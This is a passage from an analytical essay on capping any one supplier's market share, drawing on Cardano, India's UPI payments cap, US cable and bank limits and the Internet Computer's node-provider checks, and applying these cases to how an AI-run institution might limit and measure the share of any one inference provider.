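*Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (2018), which presents the theory behind the rule, first proves that the obvious alternative, rewarding each pool in proportion to its size, has no stable outcome with more than one pool. Suppose the network pays out 1 in total, running a pool costs 0.02, and someone owns 5 per cent of the coins. Alone, they earn 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. In a pool that everyone has joined, they pay only 5 per cent of the cost and earn 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049. Everyone therefore prefers the single large pool.

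Cardano removes this advantage above a certain size. Let *σ* be the pool's share of all coins, *s* the share that its operator has put in personally (the pledge), *R* the total reward and *k* the number of pools the designers want. A pool is saturated when its share reaches *z* = 1/*k*. Its reward is

*R* / (1 + *α*) × [*σ*′ + *α* *s*′ (*σ*′ − *s*′(*z* − *σ*′)/*z*) / *z*],

where *σ*′ is the smaller of *σ* and *z*, *s*′ is the smaller of *s* and *z*, and *α* sets the size of the bonus for pledging. Cardano started with *k* = 150 and raised it to 500 in December 2020, which lowered the saturation point to 0.2 per cent. A pool that grows to twice that size earns no more than before, so each member's return halves. Members then have good reason to leave, but nothing forces them to.

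The rule applies to each pool, but one operator can run several. The pledge bonus is meant to discourage this. In a saturated pool, the formula simplifies to *R*(*z* + *αs*)/(1 + *α*), so the bonus depends only on how much the operator pledges. Suppose *α* is 0.3, the value Cardano adopted, and an operator's pledge is worth 10 per cent of a saturated pool. If the operator divides the pledge equally among ten saturated pools, each pool's pledge is worth 1 per cent of that pool. The reward per coin, before fees, falls from 1.03/1.3 to 1.003/1.3 of the maximum, or by 2.6 per cent. A member who had been earning 3 per cent a year would earn about 2.9 per cent. Few members are likely to notice, and the operator can collect fees from ten pools.

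Some operators have run many Cardano pools at once. The exchange Binance, for instance, has run dozens, so counting pools overstates how widely control is spread. *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024) describes an analysis by Ovezik and Kiayias that adjusts for this, using a version of the Nakamoto coefficient based on the stake behind each operator instead of the number of pools. The saturation rule has probably kept individual pools small, but it has been much less effective at limiting how much stake one operator controls.

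### India's payment apps and a moving deadline

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people pay from a bank account through an app of their choice. On 5 November 2020, the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the network, announced a cap on each app's share of transactions. Its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020) limits each app to 30 per cent of transactions over the preceding three months. The cap took effect in January 2021, but apps already above it had two more years to comply.

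Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay together had about 80 per cent of UPI transactions in 2021, according to Outlook Business' *PhonePe, Google Pay Combined UPI Market Share Drops Below 80%* (2026). The extra time to comply with the cap therefore went to the companies that had prompted the concern, while any newcomer that reached 30 per cent would have had to stop growing at once.

The NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) explains how enforcement would work. Each payment counts towards the payer's app, and an app that works with several banks must add up its transactions across all of them. At 25 per cent, the app receives a first alert. Above 27 per cent, it must show what it is doing to stay within the cap. Above 30 per cent, it must stop accepting new users, but existing users can go on paying. The NPCI can grant an exemption for up to six months, or longer if it chooses, during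 which the app may accept up to half of its new sign-ups.

The procedure also excludes some payments, such as refunds, cashback and payments to suppliers, from an app's total but includes them in the network's total. An app's official share is therefore a little lower than its share of all payments.

Because existing users keep their accounts, the cap can reduce an app's share only as fast as the rest of the market grows. PhonePe had 45.1 per cent of transactions in October 2026. If its volume stayed constant, the network would have to grow by about 50 per cent (45.1/30 − 1) before PhonePe met the 30 per cent cap. Google Pay, with 31.9 per cent, would need network growth of only about 6 per cent. If both apps' volumes stayed constant until PhonePe complied, all the other apps together would have to more than triple theirs. Compliance would take longer in practice because existing users tend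 to make more payments each year.

NPCI has not yet enforced the cap against either company. In December 2022 it moved the deadline to the end of 2024. Its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) cites UPI's "present usage and future potential" among the reasons. In December 2024 it moved the deadline again, to 31 December 2026, and according to Outlook Business it cited operational challenges.

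A third postponement of the cap looks likely. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026) reports that, as of 30 November 2026, the NPCI had not decided whether to delay it again. A person familiar with the matter expected another, shorter postponement unless a new fee on payments to merchants took effect by the end of December. The fee would be 0.4 per cent on most merchant payments above 2,000 rupees (about $21). It was due to start on 15 October, but on 13 October the NPCI postponed it because of the festive season, according to CIOL's *NPCI May Delay UPI Market Share Cap Amid MDR Uncertainty* (2026).

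Smaller apps could spend the fee income on attracting customers, but the larger apps would collect most of it. Khaleej Times' *Big to get bigger* (2026) cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that the fee would bring payment apps up to $1.1 billion a year by March 2028, of which PhonePe and Google Pay would get about $900 million. Waiting for the fee may therefore make the cap harder to meet.

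PhonePe disputes the need for a cap. Its co-founder Rahul Chari told Business Standard that apps are completely interchangeable, so the failure of one would not endanger the system. If so, turning new users away from PhonePe should also do them little harm. Chief executive Sameer Nigam said in October that he would protest but comply if the NPCI told PhonePe to stop accepting customers (Kawale 2026, *BFSI Insight Summit*). Smaller competitors, including Amazon Pay and WhatsApp, planned to complain to the NPCI in April 2026 about how the dominant apps sign up users (Eastern Eye, *Amazon and Meta challenge PhonePe and Google Pay's 80 per cent hold*).

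The two leaders' combined share rose to 86 per cent in May 2024, more than three years after the cap took effect, and then fell to 77 per cent by October 2026. New competitors account for much of the fall. Navi and super.money, two apps launched about two years earlier, had 5.5 per cent between them by May 2026, and the NPCI's own app, BHIM, had grown to 1 per cent. Several newer apps attract users with rewards and credit cards linked to UPI. The NPCI helped by approving 20 new companies in 2024, and it plans to let small apps introduce some features first.

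### Two American limits

In the Cable Act of 1992, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to limit how many subscribers one cable company could reach. Congress worried that a large cable company could kill a new channel by refusing to carry it. The FCC set the limit at 30 per cent, and cable companies challenged it in court.

The number came from a simple calculation. The FCC estimated that a new channel needed access to 40 per cent of subscribers to survive. If a channel needs a fraction *F* of the market and *n* companies of equal size might all refuse it, each company's share can be at most

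(1 − *F*) / *n*.

With *F* = 0.4 and *n* = 2, that gives 30 per cent.

In *Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC* (2001), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FCC's choice of *n*. The FCC had assumed that the two largest companies might refuse a channel together, but it had no real evidence that they would collude. The court did not consider it unfair for each company to refuse a channel independently for its own editorial reasons. With *n* = 1, the same calculation would allow 60 per cent. The court was strict partly because choosing channels is speech protected by the First Amendment, so the government had to show that its limit did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

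The FCC adopted a new 30 per cent limit in 2007, with a more elaborate model. Comcast, the largest cable company, had about a quarter of all pay-television subscribers and challenged the limit before reaching it. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the same court struck the limit down as arbitrary because the FCC had not taken proper account of competition. By then, satellite companies served about a third of subscribers, and telephone companies were entering the market. A channel that Comcast refused could reach viewers through these competitors, and viewers who wanted the channel could switch to them.

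The rulings suggest that a government would need evidence for the percentage it chooses, including evidence about collusion and how easily customers can switch. An institution that caps its own suppliers does not have to meet this requirement. The rulings do not make every share cap unlawful, and it is unclear whether courts would treat running an AI model as speech.

The limit on bank deposits has survived since 1994, probably because it is much less strict. Under the Riegle-Neal Act, which made it easier for banks to operate across state lines, regulators generally may not approve an interstate merger that would give one bank more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. A bank may still exceed 10 per cent by attracting customers. No bank was close to the limit when Congress set it, so none had to shrink.

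JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have both since grown past 10 per cent. The law kept them from buying healthy competitors in other states, but it makes an exception for failing banks. In May 2023 regulators sold the collapsed First Republic Bank to JPMorgan, which was the largest bank and already over the limit. An emergency exemption in a cap on inference would create the same risk, because a crisis could let the largest provider make an acquisition that the cap would normally forbid.

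A similar limit on mergers would do little about concentration in AI computing, because the hyperscalers have gained share mainly by buying chips and building data centres.

### Did the caps cause the falls in share?

| Limit | Largest share when proposed or set | Did it take effect? | What happened to the largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHash.io, 39.99% | 33%, after a peak above 50% | As a promise | Kept falling until the pool closed |
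| Lido, 15 to 33% proposed | just over 30% | No, voters rejected it | Fell to about 21% |
| Rocket Pool, 22 or 33% | under 2% | As a promise | Never came near the limit |
| Cardano, 1/*k* per pool | No established pools | Yes | Pools stayed small, but some operators run many |
| UPI, 30% | Two apps with about 80% together | Not yet for those two | The two apps' share rose to 86%, then fell to 77% |
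| US cable, 30% | about 25% in 2009 | No, courts struck it down twice | Satellite took customers from cable |
| US bank deposits, 10% | Well below 10% | Yes, for mergers | Two banks grew past it |

These few cases fit the idea that a cap tends to fail if the largest company has already passed it, but they don't establish it. Only the UPI cap has been postponed repeatedly. Lido's voters rejected a limit that would have required immediate action, and GHash accepted one only after its share had fallen below it. The two limits that took effect, Cardano's and the one on bank deposits, required no established company to shrink. The Internet Computer's limits on who may supply each group of machines also apply early, when the network assigns machines and before anyone holds too many. An early cap can still fail, as the cable limit did when Comcast won in court while its share was below 30 per cent.

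Delay also made the UPI cap harder to enforce. The network handled about 2 billion payments a month when the NPCI announced the cap and more than 23 billion by May 2026. A stop on new users in 2021 would have sent much of that growth to other apps. Today the same measure would redirect less growth and would affect two companies whose customers together make most of the country's UPI payments.

Competition explains the falls in share better than the caps do. Lido lost a third of its share with no cap. GHash's largest recorded fall came before it promised to limit its share, and Bitcoin mining is still concentrated in a few pools, despite the hope that others would follow GHash's example. In India, PhonePe and Google Pay's share was higher in 2024 than in 2021, which suggests that the deadlines of 2022 and 2024 did not persuade them to hold back. The cap may still have had an indirect effect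 by giving the NPCI a reason to help smaller apps, but the NPCI could have helped them without it.

An AI-run institution has one advantage over the NPCI in that it doesn't have to persuade millions of customers to change apps. It can move existing work to other providers as soon as it has tested them and they have room for it. If it followed the UPI approach and sent only additional work elsewhere, its caseload would have to double to bring one provider's share of decisions down from 60 per cent to 30.

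## Can one provider be stopped from posing as several?

An institution can stop a provider from posing as several only if someone it trusts checks who is behind each name. Otherwise, a provider that reaches a 30 per cent cap can register a second company and supply more inference through it. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Bitcoin's proxy pools and Cardano's multi-pool operators have already shown how easily one party can appear under many names. Checks can expose invented people and empty companies, but they are less conclusive when a loan or a minority shareholding connects two real companies, because it is then debatable whether the two are one provider.

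### Why software cannot count owners

John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proved in 2002 that without a trusted authority, the members of a network cannot reliably tell one party with many names from many parties. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Sybils*, reproduce Douceur's model, which distinguishes entities, the real parties, from identities, the names they present. An honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present several. All messages pass through a shared network, so nobody can see which machine a message came from.

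Without an authority, a member of the network can test each identity directly, for instance with a puzzle that takes up a computer's whole capacity. Such a test measures resources but can't show whether two identities have the same owner. A party with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can therefore pass as *ρ* members, rounded down. If the smallest host allowed into a network had 1,000 H100-equivalents, Google, with about 5 million, could pass as 5,000 hosts. The member must also test every identity at the same time, because otherwise the same machines can retake the test under each new name and create an unlimited number of false identities.

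Members could instead accept a newcomer if *q* existing members vouch for it. If *q* is three, three dishonest members can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. A single dishonest party with four times the minimum resources can do the same, because it can pass the direct test under several names and then have those names vouch for others. If 100 honest members accept newcomers at different times and ten vouchers are enough, even a party with only the minimum resources can obtain ten identities by getting a different group of ten members to vouch for each.

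A network can therefore do without an authority only if all its members have nearly identical resources, all of them test every identity at the same time, and each identity needs more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. They are especially unrealistic for AI computing, where one company may own thousands of times as many chips as another.

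*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019) reaches a related result by looking at incentives. Its central quantity is the Sybil cost:

Sybil cost = cost to one owner of running *n* nodes − total cost to *n* owners of running one node each.

With a suitable Sybil cost (the extra cost of posing as several participants), power can become evenly distributed among the participants. If the cost is zero, the probability of an even distribution has an upper limit, which is close to zero when the richest participants have far more resources than the others. The Sybil cost was zero in every permissionless blockchain (one that anyone can join without approval) known at the time. A trusted party that verified identities could impose a cost, but the paper rejects this because it contradicts the idea of decentralisation.

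An AI-run institution chooses its suppliers and can ask them for contracts, company records and proof of who operates the machines. It has to ask because, as the two results show, no test of the machines alone will reveal their owners.

### When does splitting pay?

If votes or income are proportional to the number of machines, an owner gains nothing by dividing the machines between two names. Any rule that favours small participants lets the owner gain by splitting. Under GenLayer's square-root rule, for example, a validator that divides its deposit equally among four names doubles its chance of selection (4 × √(1/4) = 2), as long as each part meets the minimum deposit.

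A cap has a stronger effect, because capacity above the cap earns nothing until the owner puts it under another name. Suppose that a new identity lets a provider use *n* more machines for *T* months, at a profit of *π* per machine per month. The identity costs *F* to set up, including any checks, and *c* a month to maintain. With probability *p*, someone eventually discovers the deception and the provider loses *L*. Splitting then pays if

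*T*(*nπ* − *c*) > *F* + *pL*.

This covers only money. A provider that wants to control votes might split its machines at a loss.

A well-meant payment rule can reward a provider for posing as several, as it does on the Internet Computer, the blockchain whose machines vote in separate groups. According to the Internet Computer Wiki's *Node Provider Remuneration*, the network pays less for each additional machine that a provider runs in the same country. For newer machines in most of the United States, the first earns 1,294 XDR a month and each further machine earns 70 per cent as much as the one before. (XDR is the International Monetary Fund's currency unit, worth about $1.35 in May 2025.) Each machine costs an estimated 31,034 XDR over four years, or about 650 a month. The table shows the monthly result for ten such machines.

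| Registration | Payment (XDR) | Cost (XDR) | Profit (XDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider with ten machines | 4,200 | 6,500 | −2,300 |
| Two providers with five each | 7,200 | 6,500 | 700 |
| Five providers with two each | 11,000 | 6,500 | 4,500 |

The network introduced the reduction to attract many small owners. But it calculates the reduction separately for each registered provider, so an owner who would lose money as one provider can profit by registering as five.

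### The Internet Computer's limits

The Internet Computer is a useful test case because it limits compute providers directly. According to its wiki's page on *Deterministic Decentralization*, networks open to everyone tend to end up with two to four parties controlling more than half of the machines. The Internet Computer therefore decides by vote whom to admit, and chooses members for each group that differ from one another.

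Each group is usually limited to one machine per provider and two or three per country. However, the DFINITY Foundation, which helps develop the network, may supply more than one of the 43 machines in the group that runs the network's governance, and a Swiss group may have all its machines in Switzerland. A post in *New Node Provider Proposals*, a thread on the network's forum, announced that there were enough machines to meet the limits in every group, but the limits counted registered providers rather than their owners.

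The network's voters set a further limit in 2024, when the first 48-month payment period for the oldest machines was about to end. They agreed to keep paying for these machines at lower rates, but allowed each provider no more than 42. Owners with more had to sell the excess.

The limit within each group stops one provider from gaining several votes there, while the limit of 42 restricts how much of the network one provider can own and be paid for. The network also pays for machines that no group is using, so a second identity can be profitable even if it never votes. To gain control, a provider would need several identities in the same group. Five of 13 machines can block a group's decisions, and an owner with five accepted identities could place all five in one group without appearing to break any limit.

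### Allegations of linked providers

In early 2025, forum members accused several registered providers of being aliases or close associates of one another, citing similar account names and documents. In *SYBILing nodes!*, DFINITY published tests of whether three of the accused providers' machines were in their claimed locations.

The tests used a public network of measuring devices with known locations. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that answers within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away. Machines registered in Costa Rica and Panama answered nearby devices within about two milliseconds. The fastest answers from machines registered in Colombia took about ten milliseconds, which would allow a distance of 1,000 kilometres. DFINITY then measured the connections from Colombia to Panama and Costa Rica and found them so slow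 that the machines had to be in Colombia.

This ruled out one kind of deception, but one owner can have real machines in three countries. One of the accused providers denied hiding anything. She wrote that a business partner had first registered as an individual because it was quicker, and that they later used a jointly owned company, partly because some data centres accept only companies. She said they had declared all of it and could have earned more by registering several separate companies, which is correct under the payment rule. Her critic replied that she still had not explained her connection to two other accounts.

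A campaign to remove providers followed. In *Drain the Swamp*, DFINITY said it would vote against one such proposal because it saw no substantial evidence to justify removing anyone. But it acknowledged that some registered providers were connected, and began looking for ways to record these connections. Another proposal named 32 providers, but a reply in *Remove 32 Node Providers* pointed out that 30 of them had no machines.

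A participant in *Enhancing Network Decentralization* argued that nobody had identified a colluding provider or an attack by one, and that the tool for assigning machines already took known connections into account. This fairly summarizes the public evidence, but the absence of attacks doesn't show that the providers are independent, because an owner planning an attack would avoid attention until the machines were in place.

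### Two companies and one lender

The best-documented case is known because the companies involved disclosed it. In November 2024 DFINITY sold its surplus machines in a silent auction, and two newcomers, BlueAnt and Zarety, won 42 each. Their owners had both worked at DFINITY. They explained in *Transparent Node Providers* in May 2025 that both companies had paid with loans from David Fisher, an investor who already had 42 machines through his company Rivonia Holdings. Fisher had therefore financed or owned 126 machines, three times the limit for a provider.

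The owners argued that their companies were independent. The loans were unsecured, so Fisher had no claim on the machines if the companies failed to repay. He had no shares in either company and no say over the machines, which the companies intended to run themselves. The rules at the time did not define independence or require anyone to disclose their lenders. The companies had also moved the machines from the United States and France to the Isle of Man, which spread the network over more countries.

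Their critics replied that a lender has influence without owning anything, since a borrower who needs more time to repay has reason to please the lender. All three men were also directors and part-owners of a Swiss company, Sisyphus. BlueAnt and Zarety did not mention the loans when they applied to join the network in April 2025, and disclosed them only after DFINITY had rejected their applications. The owners said they had feared a witch hunt.

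Nothing in the disclosure shows that Fisher meant to control the 126 machines or evade the limit, but the incentive to do so can be estimated from the revenue. A forum member estimated that 42 machines earned about $84,000 a month, assuming $2,000 each. This is probably too high, because the official monthly rates for old machines past their first 48 months range from 1,004 to 1,234 XDR, or $57,000 to $70,000 for 42 machines. Another member thought that machines on the Isle of Man earned about 35 per cent more than those in the United States, which would raise the lower figure to about $77,000.

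The companies' costs are not public, so their profit can only be estimated. A participant in *Changes Needed for Mission 70*, a later thread about the network's finances, wrote that most providers could still cover their costs if payments for old machines fell by 40 per cent. If that is true of these companies, their profit is at least 40 per cent of revenue, or between $23,000 and $34,000 a month for 42 machines. Over the 24 months for which the network expected to pay these rates, that is roughly $550,000 to $800,000, before subtracting the purchase price of the machines.

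Both were registered in Delaware, where a company costs a few hundred dollars a year to maintain. If a new name requires only a company and a signed form, it is worthwhile for a provider to split unless the machines are expensive or discovery is likely. The limit of 42 therefore depends almost entirely on the checks.

### A disputed repair

The three men proposed to reorganise. Fisher would buy Zarety outright, BlueAnt would go to Sisyphus, in which Fisher held less than 25 per cent, and Rivonia would sell its 42 machines to an outside investor.

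In *Transparent Node Providers*, samuelburri replied for DFINITY and agreed that the existing arrangement would break the independence policy then being drafted. But voters had not yet adopted the policy, and the companies had bought their machines before anyone knew its terms. He thought it unfair to enforce the policy fully while the companies were paying for data-centre space, and recommended admitting them. If Rivonia had not sold its machines within about two months, the community could vote again. A later participant noted that the proposals had passed by a large majority, although several questions about the loans remained unanswered.

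One forum member objected that the plan would replace the loans with closer ties, because the three men would jointly own and direct BlueAnt's parent company while Fisher owned Zarety. He suggested selling Zarety to an unconnected provider and using the money to repay most of the debt. The two borrowers would then share BlueAnt and repay the rest over about a year. This would have ended all financial ties between the providers, but the borrowers would have had to give up half their machines.

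DFINITY and its critics also disagreed about whether the limit of 42 applied to a cluster, meaning a set of connected providers. DFINITY said it had never stated that the limit applied to clusters. It also said that a cluster could have only one machine in each group, so with 37 groups, a cluster of 126 machines could use at most 37 of them. Another participant replied that a working group had agreed to apply the limit to clusters. DFINITY's argument is sound about votes, as long as the list of clusters is complete, but much weaker about payments, because the network pays for idle machines too.

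### How close is too close?

In March 2025 DFINITY proposed that outside firms verify every provider's identity and its independence from the others. DFINITY itself had checked the identities of the oldest machines' providers before the network opened. Later providers only had to upload documents, which are fairly easy to forge.

The proposed test looks for the beneficial owner, the person who owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the register. It adapts guidance from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. A person counts as a company's beneficial owner if they own about 25 per cent or more of it, or control it through a senior management position, voting rights or a trust. Two providers are connected if they share a beneficial owner or if their owners are spouses, siblings, or parent and child. Loans can also connect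 two providers. After comments from providers, a revised questionnaire in April clarified that only loans from another provider or its owners counted. It also added a question about other personal and business relationships, but the answers would not automatically make two providers a cluster.

The test treats connections as transitive. If A is connected to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if they have never dealt with each other. An owner therefore can't separate two companies by putting an intermediary between them.

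The 25 per cent line attracted the most criticism. A participant in *Transparent Node Providers* asked why a stake of 24.9 per cent should make someone independent, and how many such stakes one provider could hold. If the test looked only at shareholdings, there would be no limit. A person with 42 machines and 24.9 per cent of four other companies with 42 machines each would have an economic interest in

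42 + 4 × 0.249 × 42 ≈ 84 machines,

but would count as the owner of 42. A post in *Enhancing Network Decentralization* argued that the line was designed to tell banks when to investigate a customer, not to establish whether two parties are independent. The two purposes do differ. A bank that misses a minority owner can still examine the company's payments, whereas a voting group that misses one counts a connected vote as independent.

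A lower shareholding threshold would catch more connections but require more disclosure, and no percentage would have caught Fisher's loans. The choice of criteria can decide the result. The original three companies were independent by shareholdings alone, but became a cluster once loans were considered. The reorganised companies would also have counted as independent by shareholdings if Fisher's stake in Sisyphus was below 25 per cent. But the April questionnaire listed board membership as a form of control, and Fisher was a director of Sisyphus, so BlueAnt and Zarety would probably still have counted as connected.

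Even a correct list of clusters helps only if someone uses it. In *Adjusting Target Topology for Caffeine Scaling* (2025), Lorimer voted against a proposed group of 13 machines because two belonged to the same cluster, even though the group's statistics showed 13 different providers and 13 different owners.

### What the checks achieved

In 2025 the network's voters adopted a pilot that combined the longer questionnaire with audits by outside firms. A post in *New Node Provider Proposals* proposed applying both to all new providers at once, but the motion did not specify whether a provider had to pass the audit before joining.

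The pilot's first completed audit was of ParaFi Technologies NS, which bought Rivonia's machines. LaCosta, who reviews proposals for new node providers, wrote in *New Node Provider Proposals* that the transfer covered 14 machines in New York and 28 in Jacksonville. LaCosta was willing to admit ParaFi before the audit but not to approve its payments. In July, ZoLee supported removing Rivonia from the register because it had no machines left (*New Node Provider Proposals*).

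The auditor concluded that ParaFi was independent and found no ownership or controlling relationship with Rivonia or with 9Yards Capital, Fisher's investment firm. But 9Yards listed ParaFi as an investment on its website. When forum members asked, ParaFi said that 9Yards had held less than 1 per cent since a transaction in 2019. At ParaFi's request, the auditor did not publish the exact ownership percentages.

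A stake of less than 1 per cent would not normally give anyone control, so the auditor's conclusion may well be right. Lorimer objected that members of the public had found the connection, while the auditor seemed to have relied on documents and an interview that the company supplied. If so, an audit can catch a careless provider but not a well-organised dishonest one. A defender of the audit replied that ParaFi was a group of companies and that the two statements referred to different parts of it.

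Other reviewers worried about demanding too much. One argued that more intrusive audits would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, and so concentrate the network further. The arithmetic supports this. If an audit cost $20,000 a year and each machine earned $2,000 a month, a provider with 42 machines would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on the audit, and one with four machines would spend 21 per cent. A flat audit fee makes false identities more expensive to maintain, but also raises costs for honest small providers.

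The pilot continued into the autumn of 2025, and at least one more provider passed. A participant in *Node Provider Audit discussion* argued that the network's voters, not DFINITY, should choose the auditors. In the same discussion, Lorimer suggested that every provider deposit a stake, which would go to anyone who proved that the provider had lied about its ownership. Anyone willing to pay could also commission an audit from a reputable firm. The scheme would give outsiders a reason to investigate, though a provider's rivals could harass it with repeated audits.

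DFINITY had earlier proposed that providers lock up half of their payments for a year. Several providers objected that they needed the money for electricity and data-centre space. The deposit might also have been too small to deter a provider from posing as several. It would have grown to six months' revenue, but a provider with a 40 per cent profit margin makes a profit equal to 9.6 months' revenue over two years. If its machines had been cheap enough, a provider caught after two years would lose its deposit and still come out ahead. A provider caught in the first few months would also lose most of its expected profit, so fast detection can be a stronger deterrent than a larger deposit.

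By early 2026 the network was planning to change its mix of machines. Williams and Assmann (2026), in *Mission 70 and Accelerating the Internet Computer Economy*, proposed lower payments for the oldest machines and smaller groups of newer ones, whose chips can shield data from their operators. Registration and the rules for combining providers would remain. A forum member warned in *Changes Needed for Mission 70* that four clusters controlled 42 per cent of the newer machines. There were 391 newer machines and 1,030 old ones, so the clusters would have had about 12 per cent of the total if they owned none of the old ones. If the old machines left, the clusters' share would rise to 42 per cent without their buying anything. Others in the thread thought the danger was exaggerated, because the network knows who its providers are and could sue them.

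Owners may soon withdraw the old machines. A participant in *Mission 70 is now here* expected the extended payments for them to run out by the end of 2026, although many owners might stay on for lower payments.

Williams and Assmann also want to let providers offer virtual machines that run in ordinary commercial clouds. Several providers could then pass every ownership test and still rent from the same cloud company. The existing limits on data-centre companies would cover this only if the network applied them to the cloud company that operates the hardware.

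### Which AI companies count as one provider?

Large AI providers are easier to identify than the owners of anonymous machines. Google cannot easily pretend to be an unknown company in Panama, because its data centres are visible, its accounts are public and thousands of employees would know. It would also gain little by doing so for one customer. Suppose a foundation spends $10,000 a month on inference and caps each provider at 30 per cent. A false identity could bring a provider with a 40 per cent margin at most another $3,000 of business a month, or $1,200 of profit, which is too little for any large company to risk its reputation.

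For a small host on an inference marketplace, by contrast, a second account may cost almost nothing, and the same false name can win business from hundreds of institutions. Each institution's checks would then have to deter a host that earns money from all of them. Institutions could share the cost of checking by accepting the same audits, but an auditor's mistake would then affect them all.

For large companies, the harder problem is that their ordinary business connects them to one another in many ways. The examples below come from the market in 2025 and 2026.

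| Connection | Example | Whose share should the inference count towards? |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | OpenRouter passes a request to a host | The host that operates the machines |
| Subsidiary | Two companies with the same parent | The parent |
| Rented capacity | Microsoft serves customers from CoreWeave's machines | CoreWeave, and Microsoft too if it controls the software |
| Whole data centre leased | Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI | Both, because either could stop the service |
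| Minority investment | Google owns part of Anthropic | Depends on the rights and contracts that come with the investment |

If the same inference counts towards two companies, the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. This does no harm if the institution wants to know how much each company could disrupt. If Microsoft supplies 30 per cent of an institution's inference, all of it on CoreWeave's machines, and CoreWeave supplies another 20 per cent directly, CoreWeave could interrupt half the total.

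Minority investments are the hardest to classify. Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent in October 2025. Google held 14 per cent of Anthropic, with no votes and no board seat, according to court documents reported earlier that year. A 25 per cent ownership threshold would count Microsoft and OpenAI as one provider but Google and Anthropic as two. Britain's competition authority drew a similar distinction. It decided in November 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, and in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

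Those decisions were about mergers, whereas an institution is concerned with who has power over the developer of its model. Google supplies many of the chips that Anthropic uses, so it could interrupt Anthropic's service even if it owned no shares. A supply contract can give a cloud company more power over a model developer than a minority stake does, just as Fisher's loans mattered even though he owned no part of the companies that borrowed from him.

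The Internet Computer's transitive rule would also work badly here if it covered small stakes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. If every investment counted as a connection, these three largest cloud companies would be linked through Anthropic and treated as a single provider with most of the market. Hardly any institution could then comply with a 30 per cent cap. Setting a 25 per cent ownership threshold would remove these links, but also some that may matter.

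A cap with two levels would avoid both extremes. An institution could limit each operator, together with everything it controls, to 30 per cent of the work, and limit any two operators connected by a minority stake, a large loan or a major supply contract to a combined 45 per cent. If Google's machines and Anthropic's own machines each did 25 per cent, both would meet the lower limit, but their combined 50 per cent would exceed the higher one, and the institution would have to move five percentage points of the work to other operators. Because the higher limit applies only to pairs, it would not treat the whole industry as a single provider. A limit of 45 per cent keeps each pair below a majority, but an institution that needs two-thirds votes would have to set it below one third so that no pair could block a decision.

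These rules depend on information that suppliers may not volunteer. An institution can require each supplier to name the operator of the machines, its large owners and lenders, and any company whose capacity it rents, and to report changes within a few days. If the answers are false, the contract can let the institution leave without penalty and recover some of its payments. A yearly check is not enough, because a company can sell a stake before an audit and buy it back afterwards. A provider's actual share of the institution's inference can also change overnight, without any change in ownership, if a cloud company covers a shortage by renting another company's machines.

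## Can outsiders measure who runs how much inference?

Anyone who enforces a cap has to know how much inference took place, who operated the machines and which model produced the answers. An institution can count its own requests fairly accurately, but the high end of a careful outside estimate of one large company's compute can be 2.5 times the low end. Researchers have developed good ways to check which model produced an answer. Proving who operated the machine is harder, and the most developed method relies on certificates from the cloud company itself.

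### Tokens, operations, spending or chip-hours

The choice of unit matters a lot when providers run models of different sizes. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, so a model with 200 billion parameters needs about 20 times as much computing per token as one with 10 billion. Suppose an institution buys from five providers. One runs a large model, one runs a small model and three run medium-sized models. The figures in this example are invented.

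| | Large model | Small model | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Tokens | 10 million (10%) | 40 million (40%) | 17 million (17%) |
| Operations | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ (41%) | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ (8%) | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ (17%) |
| Spending | $60 (33%) | $20 (11%) | $33 (19%) |
| Chip-hours | 10 (25%) | 8 (20%) | 7.3 (18%) |

Under a 30 per cent cap, the provider of the large model exceeds the limit if the cap counts operations or spending, the provider of the small model exceeds it if the cap counts tokens, and no provider exceeds it if the cap counts chip-hours. Chip-hours also distort the comparison, because a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one, and a provider that leaves its chips half idle appears to run more inference than it does.

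Even when a model's size is public, an outsider can easily miscount its operations, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, Llama 4 Maverick has 401 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its operations about 25-fold.

Tokens are easier to count, but they also differ in how much compute they take. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a model typically processes input tokens three to five times as fast as it generates output tokens. Kakkad and colleagues therefore suggest comparing output tokens, or a weighted mix of input and output. Reasoning models add a further problem, because they produce text that customers pay for but may never see. OpenAI shows only summaries of this reasoning, according to Ansari, so customers have to trust the provider's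 count. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing providers, treats an inflated count as a special case of serving the wrong model, so one audit could cover both.

### How wide are outside estimates?

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was using between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's 90 per cent range. The median estimates for the other four leading developers add up to 4.54 million. If those are right, DeepMind's share of the five developers' total was somewhere between

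1.008 / (1.008 + 4.544) ≈ 18 per cent

and

2.549 / (2.549 + 4.544) ≈ 36 per cent.

An outsider could not tell from this whether DeepMind met a 30 per cent cap. With the same relative uncertainty, a regulator could be 95 per cent sure of a breach only once its central estimate of the share reached about 40 per cent.

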